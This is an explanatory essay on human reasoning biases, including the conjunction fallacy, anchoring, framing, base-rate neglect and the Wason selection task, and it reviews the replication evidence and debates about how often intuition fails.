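The second statement was the choice of 85%, and it cannot be right. Let A be "Linda is a bank teller" and B be "Linda is an active feminist". Every bank teller is either an active feminist or not, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

The last term cannot be less than zero, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Among 1,000 women like Linda, 20 might be bank tellers, 15 of them active feminists. The probabilities are then 2% for the first statement and 1.5% for the second. If all 20 were feminists, the two probabilities would be equal.

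Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. When the two statements were part of a list of eight, 89% of students with no training in statistics and 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them the wrong way round. Doctors made the same mistake about patients. They tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than "partial paralysis" in a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Their error rate averaged 91% over five such problems.

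Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this error because they judge how well Linda fits each description and report that as a probability. Another group of students ranked the same statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. The average rankings for resemblance and probability were almost identical. When the experimenters described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman", hardly anyone made the error.

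### What did people think the question meant?

Perhaps people correctly answered a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "believable" in ordinary speech. Listeners usually assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be pointless if the question were only about which class includes which, so listeners look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful.

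Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual choice. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imagined person who spoke poor German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who made the usual choice gave no mathematical explanation. This suggests that many of the students had not read the word mathematically, but they had already answered the problem, so some may have picked a meaning that suited their answer.

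People might also take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", since the other option mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and tried several other versions:

| Version | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement separately from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Compare with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
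| Choose which statement to bet on, to win an imaginary $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 36% |

One of their problems avoids the words "probable" and "and", so a different understanding of "probable" can't explain wrong answers to it. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenter will roll it 20 times. A player picks a sequence and wins $25 if it appears in the rolls. The main choices were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a G in front, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does. The chance that any given five rolls in a row match RGRRR is (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.8%. The chance that any given six match GRGRRR is (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)², or about 0.5%. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

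*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020) reviews later attempts to remove misunderstandings. Some researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, so that people would not take "bank teller" to mean that. Others had people bet on future events and reminded them that a bet on two events would pay only if both happened. Errors became less common, but most answers were usually still wrong. According to the review, the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but a well-chosen scenario can still produce errors in more than half of judgements.

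In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (2010), the economists Charness, Karni and Levin found lower error rates when they gave the two-statement version to 361 students in California. Of those who worked alone for a fixed fee, 58% made the error. The figure fell to 33% when a correct answer earned $4, and to 10% when students could also discuss the problem in groups of three. They conclude that economists need not worry about the fallacy. But students in the paid version also learned that there was a correct answer, which may have shown them that the experimenters wanted more than an opinion. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students, after accepting that the rule was valid, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

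Discussion also helped less than it could have. If anyone who saw the answer always convinced the other two, an error rate of 33% for individuals would fall to 0.33³, or about 4%, in groups of three. It fell only to 10%, so some students apparently heard the right argument and weren't persuaded.

When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists", people may count the bank tellers and add the feminists. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan of analysis in advance. They put such questions to 1,032 people, each of whom saw only one wording. Using "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread, made no difference. The average answer was 19.6 for that wording, 18.8 for "bank tellers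 and feminists", and 9.9 for "bank tellers".

The same people also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 such men would be Republicans and 15.2 would be both Republicans and artists, so their estimates did not show the error. An earlier study had found the error with James in some experiments but not others. So the conjunction fallacy is real, but whether people commit it depends heavily on the story.

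One experiment in the 2020 review tested which details lead people to judge a combination more probable than one of its parts. Participants were told that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. The music lessons statement accounted for 83% of the wrong answers, even though nearly everyone owns an umbrella. If people were combining probabilities badly, they should have chosen the umbrella statement more often. They seem instead to respond to how much the violin degree raises the probability of music lessons.

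People may be quite good at judging how much a piece of evidence raises a probability. Researchers surveyed 200 students at University College London about things like driving licences and cigars, then asked other students how strongly a person's sex counted as evidence for each habit, and how probable the habit was. The students judged evidence more accurately than probability, and their judgements of evidence were also more consistent when they repeated the task about a week later. Intuition about Linda may therefore be a fairly reliable guide to what her past is evidence for, but it leads to error when people use it to judge probability.

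### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives an example from a 1995 experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Some students said whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than 70 miles, others whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, and then they estimated its length. According to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that compares attempts to repeat such studies, the median estimates were 300 miles in the first group, 1,500 in the second, and 800 among students who saw no number. The river is about 2,300 miles long.

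In 2014, the first Many Labs project, in which teams around the world ran the same experiments, provided a much larger test. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of the 1995 questions with more than 5,000 people, and the anchor moved estimates in all 36 samples. (This is Richard Klein, not the Gary Klein who studied fire commanders.) The effect sizes were larger than in the original study, but the gaps in feet or miles were smaller, according to the LessWrong post. For the height of Mount Everest, the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups fell from about 34,500 feet to 22,700. One possible reason the effect sizes still rose is that the answers were less spread out.

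Few findings in psychology have as much evidence behind them as the anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect size of 0.83, which remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Anchoring is less clearly an error. If a shop assistant asks whether you want to spend more or less than £400 on a coat, you can reasonably guess that many of the coats cost about that much. People in an experiment may likewise assume that nobody would ask whether Everest is higher than 2,000 feet unless 2,000 were a sensible figure. The Many Labs version can't rule this out, because participants were told whether the true value was above or below the anchor. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found smaller effects when the anchor was a poorer clue and when people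 felt they knew more about the subject. Both results are what we would expect if people were using the anchor as evidence.

This objection doesn't apply when people believe the number is random. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous demonstration, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. But later results with random numbers are mixed. In 2003, Dan Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for things such as wine. Students with higher digits then named higher prices. Two later teams set the anchor by rolling dice in front of people and found no effect. Those people were naming prices at which they would sell rather than buy,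 so the dice may not be the reason for the different result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports small or absent effects for random numbers. I therefore trust anchoring most when people could take the number as a hint about the answer.

Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. In the traditional account, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In another, the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so someone who considers a high figure for the Mississippi's length thinks of facts that make the river seem long. The metastudy's results fit the traditional account better, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from the anchor, which that account requires.

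### Framing

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. The health authorities had to choose between two programmes, which the experimenters described to one group by the number saved and to another by the number who would die:

| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme | Chose the safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% |
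| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two rows offer the same choice. The expected number of survivors is also the same for both programmes, because 1/3 × 600 is 200. Neither programme is the right answer, so the error, if there is one, is that the majority preference changes when only the wording does.

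Kahneman and Tversky explained the change with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and the wording changes that starting point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 lives doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer a certain 200 to a one-third chance of 600. Similarly, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people will gamble to avoid a certain 400.

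The two versions may not mean the same thing to a reader. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and in conversation people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. On that reading, a programme that saves at least 200 is better than one in which at least 400 die. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read the numbers this way, and that the framing effect vanished when he added "exactly" to them. Two years later, Chick, Reyna and Corbin clarified the wording in their own experiments and still found the effect. So the incomplete wording may explain some of the original difference, but probably not all.

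Unlike in the Linda problem, nobody in the framing experiment contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But if the same facts lead to opposite choices, at least one of the two intuitions depends on something besides the facts, and a person who has seen only one version can't tell which.

### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each one he told them whether it fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure.

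A typical student suspects that the numbers go up by two. She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and both fit. After a few more successes she announces her rule and learns that it is wrong. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. For only six students was the first rule they announced correct. To discover her mistake, the student had to try numbers that broke her own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, and see that they fitted Wason's.

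Wason took this as a failure to look for evidence against one's own idea, which later psychologists called confirmation bias. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha proposed instead that people follow a "positive test strategy", which means trying cases that should fit if their idea is right. This is often a good way to find out that one is wrong. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers going up by two", a student who suspected only "going up by two" could have tried 3, 5, 7, which fits her idea, and Wason's answer of "no" would have refuted it.

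The strategy fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the one people guess from 2, 4, 6, so every example that fits their guess also fits the rule. Outside the laboratory, people's guesses are often too broad instead, and testing examples that fit them can reveal the error. A doctor who suspects that a shellfish causes a rare rash will learn more by examining people who ate it than by examining a random sample of people who didn't. If the shellfish eaters have no rash, she has to reconsider her suspicion.

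How the task divides the possibilities also affects whether people find the rule. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people that there were two rules, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all other sets, called "MED". This gave people a reason to explore sets that did not fit their idea of DAX, and most found the rule at the first attempt.

"Confirmation bias" also means favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. This is different from choosing uninformative tests, as Wason's students did, since they had no stake in whether the numbers went up by two. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it, two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done. Some of this may be reasonable, since anyone who read that smoking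 prevents lung cancer would rightly look for a flaw in the method. It becomes an error when people give their existing belief too much weight, but this experiment could not measure how much was too much.

### The bias blind spot

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked people how prone they were to various biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. Students rated themselves as less prone than both the average American and their classmates. Travellers at an airport rated themselves as less prone than the other travellers. The researchers named this the bias blind spot.

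In a follow-up, people rated themselves on several good qualities, and most placed themselves above average. They then read that people tend to do this. Most still said their own ratings were accurate, or even too modest.

According to the researchers, people use different evidence to look for bias in themselves and in others. A woman checking her own judgement, for example, searches her thoughts for signs of prejudice or self-interest. She finds none, because the processes that produce biases are mostly unconscious, and concludes that she was objective. She can't look into her brother's thoughts, so she judges him by his behaviour, and notices that he always seems to find the referee unfair when his team loses.

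People who say they are less biased than average can be right. Students at a selective university, for example, might be less prone to some errors than the average American. Most members of a group can even be less biased than the group's average. If nine people each make one biased judgement a day and a tenth makes 21, the average is 3, and nine of the ten are right to say they do better. So we can't tell from the ratings alone who is mistaken.

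Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich therefore compared the ratings with performance in 2012. They gave people several classic problems and asked them how biased they and other people were. People with a smaller blind spot did no better on the problems, and people with higher cognitive ability scores had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. People's confidence in their own objectivity was a poor guide to whether they would avoid the errors, much as Kahneman and Klein say that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

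### How well have the findings held up?

Since about 2011, psychologists have repeated many famous experiments with larger samples and found that a good number of them fail. The first Many Labs project covered 13 effects with 6,344 people. Some were judgement biases, and others came from social psychology. These are the effect sizes for some of each:

| Finding | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
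| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Gambler's fallacy about past rolls of dice | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Sunk cost | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Imagining contact with an outsider reduces prejudice | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Seeing a flag makes people more conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seeing money increases support for the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |

In the sunk-cost question, people were more willing to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. In the gambler's fallacy question, people guessed that a man had been rolling dice for longer if he had just rolled three sixes than if he had rolled two sixes and a three.

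The experiments in the last two rows tested social priming, the idea that a faint reminder can change people's attitudes or behaviour without their noticing. In the money experiment, people answered questions on a web page with a faint picture of $100 bills behind the text. Priming experiments are sometimes grouped with the research on biases, partly because Kahneman described them with confidence in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He later admitted that he had relied too much on small studies. But participants in priming experiments are not solving a problem that has a right answer, so the experiments' failure to replicate is no reason to doubt that people get the Linda problem wrong.

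Findings about judgement can also fail to replicate. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen, or 54%, held up by the usual statistical test, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people will travel across town to save a few dollars on a cheap item, but not to save the same amount on an expensive one, held up. A form of anchoring in which a number that merely appears nearby sways people's estimates did not. People did not predict better sales for a phone named P97 than for one named P17. *Many Labs 2* also failed to confirm a 1993 finding that people may choose a parent with striking virtues and faults both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it.

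Ruggeri and an international team (2020) reran the 1979 experiments on choices between gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had used as the basis for prospect theory. They tested about 4,100 people from 19 countries, compared with between 64 and 141 in each of the original samples. Nearly all the patterns reappeared, though often more weakly.

Evidence for a bias is weaker when it is tested outside a questionnaire. *Anchoring in economics* combines 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, and finds a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. FORRT's public record of replications includes an entry, *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, on a study of whether anchors change what residents will pay for equipment to manage rainwater. When Li and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, they estimated an effect of 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval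 from −3.4% to 10%. That estimate is too small to match the original claim, and the true effect may be zero. People have more reasons to resist an irrelevant number when they are buying something for their own house than when a stranger asks them about Mount Everest.

### Does a long list of biases mean frequent errors?

Published lists of cognitive biases now have well over a hundred entries, but their length doesn't show how often intuition fails. To measure that, researchers would have to draw judgements at random from daily life and check them. Experimenters have mostly looked for problems that people tend to get wrong, because a problem that everyone gets right doesn't reveal much about how people think. Tversky and Kahneman say that they built their problems to produce conjunction errors, and that the results give no unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. They compare their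 method to the study of optical illusions, and add that it "neither assumes nor entails that people are perceptually or cognitively inept".

Small changes to their problems show how much the choice of story matters. Another of their characters, Bill, is clever but dull. Most people thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby. But people correctly rated the statement that Bill is bored by music *and* plays jazz as less likely than either half. Someone who had tested only that statement, or only the story of James, might have concluded that people understand conjunctions very well.

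Many entries also describe the same habit, judging by resemblance, in different settings. Linda seems like a feminist, so people overestimate the chance that she is a feminist bank teller. Julie, who read early, seems like a good student, so people overestimate her grades. Resemblance also helps to explain base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how common something is. In 2023 Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff argued that many separately named biases come from a few basic beliefs, such as "my experience is a reasonable reference" or "I am good", combined with a tendency to process information in ways that fit those beliefs. If they are right, people have fewer distinct faults than the number of named biases suggests.

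Some named biases are opposites. After five reds in a row, a gambler may expect black because it is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy, or another red, which is the hot-hand fallacy. Psychologists also have names for giving too much weight to the first thing one hears and to the last, and for being too confident and not confident enough. Each of these biases may be real under some conditions. But when opposite mistakes both have names, almost any wrong answer can count as an example of a known bias, and the name explains little unless psychologists can predict which mistake people will make.

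The errors could also be more common than the experiments suggest. Tversky and Kahneman regard the conjunction fallacy as an extreme symptom of a general tendency to overrate whatever fits a stereotype or comes easily to mind. A person can greatly overrate the chance that Linda is a feminist without breaking any rule of probability. The conjunction rule let experimenters prove a mistake without knowing the true chances. When a juror finds a detailed story of the crime more convincing than a vague one, there is usually no such proof of error.

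## Laboratory experiments in which the errors shrink

Many of the errors that Tversky and Kahneman found appear or disappear with small changes to the story. Other experimenters have deliberately changed how the numbers are presented, what the problem is about, how many people work on it together or how long they have, while keeping all or nearly all of the problem's logic. If people then do much better, they had more ability than they showed on the original problem.

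### Base rates and medical tests

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people take account of base rates, meaning how common something is. They told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read a few descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Jack, who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles, sounded like an engineer. Dick was able, motivated and well liked, which fits either job.

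*Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, 2002) reports that the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Dick's description gave no clue to his job, so the best answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. The groups should also have differed about Jack. If his description fits four times as large a share of engineers as of lawyers, the probability that he is an engineer is 63% with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers (odds of 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7 to 1) and 90% with the numbers reversed (odds of 4 × 70/30, or about 9.3 to 1).

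Base-rate neglect matters more in medicine. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues put a question to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? The most common answer, from 45% of them, was 95%. Only 18% came close to the right answer, which is about 2% if the test never misses a case:

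P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers of people. Among 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So only 1 of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill. The people who answered 95% seem to have confused the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of positive results that are correct.

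The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby gave students a version of the Harvard problem in counts like these, and 76% solved it. However, they also told the students that the test always detects the disease, a detail missing from the Harvard question, and explained what a false positive is, so some of the improvement may come from clearer wording.

### How much do counts help?

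Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) made a more careful comparison in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. Sixty students in Salzburg each worked through 15 problems twice, once with percentages and once with counts. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those women test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without cancer. In counts, 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, 8 of the 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

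Some versions gave only the two figures needed for the last step: how many women have cancer and test positive, and how many test positive altogether.

| Figures supplied | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the usual figures | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two needed for the last step | 28% | 50% |

An answer counted as correct only if the student's written working also showed a valid method, so lucky guesses can't explain these results. The second row suggests that arithmetic is part of the difficulty, since students given percentages did better when they had fewer steps. But students given percentages and fewer steps still did worse than those given counts and more steps.

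Counts help experts too. In a later study of physicians by the same researchers, 46% reached the right answer when given counts, compared with about 10% when given percentages (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

Across many experiments, the success rates are lower. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) describes an early version of a meta-analysis of two decades of such studies. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), the published version estimates that about 4% of people solve these problems with percentages and 24% with counts. Diagrams raise the figures to 26% and 47%. Without a diagram, counts therefore make success about six times as common, but about three in four people still get the wrong answer.

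Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found one reason for these failures. They gave two problems to 180 students in Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, and asked them to write down their calculations. When a problem was stated in counts, 49% of the students converted the counts to percentages, the method German schools teach.

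| Form of the problem | Correct when students calculated with percentages | Correct when they calculated with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 13% | 53% |
| Counts | 9% | 61% |

Although the students chose their own method, those who chose counts do not seem to have been better at mathematics. Students on the most demanding mathematics course solved far more of the problems than the others but were no more likely to choose counts.

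Of the students who had counts and used them, 39% still made mistakes. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites evidence that success falls sharply when a problem needs more than one arithmetical step, even if the steps are easy. Some people can't see which numbers to add, and others may not make the effort.

### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. They imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that he has the disease. She can ignore the base rate because it has already affected her counts. If the disease were more common, she would have seen more than eight people with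 both the disease and the symptom. Percentages are a recent invention, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that the mind's methods of learning from experience work on counts. On their view, people's errors with percentages don't show that they lack such methods, just as a pocket calculator's failure with Roman numerals wouldn't show that it can't multiply.

Only the counts that researchers call natural frequencies have this advantage. These are counts of cases as they turn up, without anyone fixing how many people with and without the disease to include. Suppose instead that a researcher tests 100 women with breast cancer and 100 without. About 80 of the first group and 10 of the second will test positive. Someone who treats these counts as the old doctor treats hers will conclude that 89% of women with a positive test have cancer (80 out of 90), when the true figure is about 8%.

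Other psychologists think counts help because they make it obvious which groups are part of which. The 8 women are among the 10, and the 10 are among the 1,000. On this "nested sets" account, anything else that makes these relations clear should also help. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Miroslav Sirota's team taught some students with frequencies and others with statements about chances. Both groups improved by about the same amount. In another study, when a diagram displayed all the relevant figures, advanced medical students solved 73% of problems in percentages and 80% of those in counts.

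Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their theory included these relations from the start. They also showed that natural frequencies require fewer calculations, which would help any reasoner, whatever its evolutionary history. The experiments are therefore good evidence that counts help, but only weakly support the claim that people inherited a mechanism for them. Fenwick and colleagues see counts as one of several aids for beginners, and point out that some people with mathematical training succeed without them.

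### Wason's four cards

Peter Wason, who invented the 2-4-6 task, also devised the most studied puzzle in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule.

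The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels have even numbers behind them. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five got this right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "22" and "16". Most people see at once that they should check how old the beer drinker is and what the 16-year-old is drinking. The "beer" and "16" cards match the A and the 7.

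Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments with three sorts of rule:

| Sort of rule | Experiments | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday facts, such as how someone travels to a city | 44 | 29% |
| What people may or must do, such as the drinking rule | 80 | 64% |

The percentages are higher than the true success rates because they leave out everyone who didn't make one of the four most common selections. In one large experiment with an abstract rule, 20 of 351 people chose correctly, which is 6% of everyone but 9% of those who made one of the common selections. This inflation is much too small to explain the difference between abstract rules and rules about behaviour.

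### Do people have an instinct for catching cheaters?

Cosmides and Tooby think the drinking rule is easy because natural selection gave people a specialised ability to detect cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. Such an ability is plausible because our ancestors would have found it hard to sustain cooperation if they couldn't spot cheaters.

The theory predicts that someone who reads the rule "If you fill up the tank, you may drive my car" as a bargain will check the cards for people who drove the car and people who didn't fill up. The logic of an "if" sentence instead requires checking those who filled up and those who didn't drive. Cosmides reported in 1989 that people mostly chose the cards that would expose cheaters. So people seem to look for cheaters rather than reason more logically about bargains, and looking for cheaters usually happens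 to give the logical answer.

Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, tested whether the search for cheaters takes any effort. They gave 281 Belgian students either an unfamiliar social bargain or an unfamiliar rule with no bargain. After reading the story, some students had to remember a pattern of four dots while they chose their cards. Remembering the dots worsened performance on the rule with no bargain, with an effect size of 0.43, but had no detectable effect on the social bargain.

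In another of their experiments, students who scored higher on a short reasoning test did better on the ordinary rule, with a correlation of 0.38, but the correlation for the social rule was only 0.16. With about 55 students in each group, this difference could easily be chance, so the experiment with the dots is the stronger evidence.

It shows that people can solve the social version by intuition. But an effortless ability can be learned rather than inherited, as reading is. Cosmides and Tooby's supporters also cite good performance among the Shiwiar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and among children as young as four. Both results make it less likely that the ability depends on formal schooling. But children everywhere hear about promises, taking turns and fairness, and could learn the ability that way.

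A simpler explanation is that the abstract and beer versions pose different problems. In the abstract version, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the beer version, the rule is in force and they have to find out who is breaking it, which directs their attention to the right cards. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general rules about permission and apply them to such cases. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, even though someone who forgets the gloves hasn't cheated anyone. Cosmides and Tooby explain this with a separate evolved ability for dealing with hazards. They may be right, but their theory becomes hard to test if it adds a new ability for each new success.

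People can also do well when the rule is factual rather than social. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto reported in 1995 that factual rules became much easier to test when the story made a case that would break the rule easy to imagine and worth looking for. This suggests that people can search for counterexamples but often don't think to.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater went further in 1994 and argued that the usual "wrong" answer, turning over A and 4, is sensible. A doctor who suspects that a shellfish causes a rash would examine people who ate it and ask people with the rash what they ate. She wouldn't question thousands of people without the rash in case one of them had eaten the shellfish, even though such a person would be a counterexample. Similarly, if people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger world in which vowels and even numbers are rare, turning over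 A and 4 is a good way to learn about the rule. But experimenters usually ask only about the four cards on the table.

Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called this number embarrassing. To eliminate some, they tested whether people choose each card independently of the others. For every experiment, they ran 10,000 simulations in which the choices were independent. The real selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, which counts against theories that treat each card separately. Only two of the remaining theories predicted how often people make each selection. The one that fitted better was by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, who was also one of the three researchers. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer, whose theory came second, criticised the analysis. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reports the reply.

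*50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises the current version of the winning theory, in which people pick the cards that match the rule by intuition and look for counterexamples by deliberating. This theory fits the abstract task well, but when the rule is a bargain, people seem to find the counterexamples without deliberating. Whether intuition fails therefore depends on what the rule is about.

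### Reasoning with other people

Groups are much better than individuals at the abstract card task. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 32 students working alone and 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups.

Perhaps each successful group had one member who knew the answer and told the others. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the task alone, the chance that a group of six includes at least one solver is

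1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 43%

So some groups probably solved a task that no member would have solved alone. But the 9% is based on only three successful students. If the true rate were 20%, the same calculation would give 74%, and having one member who could solve the task alone would explain nearly all of the groups' success. A rate of 20% is unlikely, because individuals in other experiments typically succeed about 10% of the time.

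To explain results like this, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and avoid being misled by them. If so, it makes sense that people are biased and lazy when they argue for their own view, because they gain little by looking for objections that a listener will soon raise anyway. Listeners should be more demanding, because accepting a bad argument could harm them.

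In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this difference by having people solve reasoning problems, write down their arguments, and then judge arguments that supposedly came from someone else. One of these was actually their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when it supported a wrong answer. In earlier experiments by Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier, a person with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident.

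These results are strong for problems whose answers can be proved. Someone who asks "but what if there's a vowel behind the 7?" has nearly settled the matter. Even so, some groups that discussed the Linda problem still got it wrong. Juries and cabinets seldom have such a decisive argument, and a group whose members already agree may become more extreme because nobody raises objections. Mercier and Sperber accept this and say their theory predicts it.

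Critics also doubt the evolutionary claim. A hunter who works out from faint tracks where an animal went benefits from good reasoning even when he is alone. Selection could have favoured reasoning for tracking, planning and toolmaking before anyone used it in debate. The experiments can't settle this, because the fact that people reason better in groups doesn't show that reasoning evolved for use in groups. They do support the more modest claim that people are better at finding faults in other people's reasoning than in their own.

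### The bat-and-ball problem

The reasoning test that Van Lier and colleagues used includes a question that the psychologist Shane Frederick popularized in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people think of 10 cents, and many of them give that answer. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is 5 cents.

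Psychologists have often used this problem to illustrate how fast and slow thinking work together. In the usual account, everyone's first intuition is 10 cents, and those who answer correctly have stopped to think and corrected themselves. To test this, experimenters have people answer twice. People first answer under a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves little opportunity to deliberate. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer.

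In seven such studies of the bat-and-ball problem, published in 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that many of the people whose final answer was right had already been right the first time. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with a different method, having people think aloud while they worked on Frederick's questions. In 77% of the cases where someone finished with the right answer, they had started with that answer or with a line of thought that led to it.

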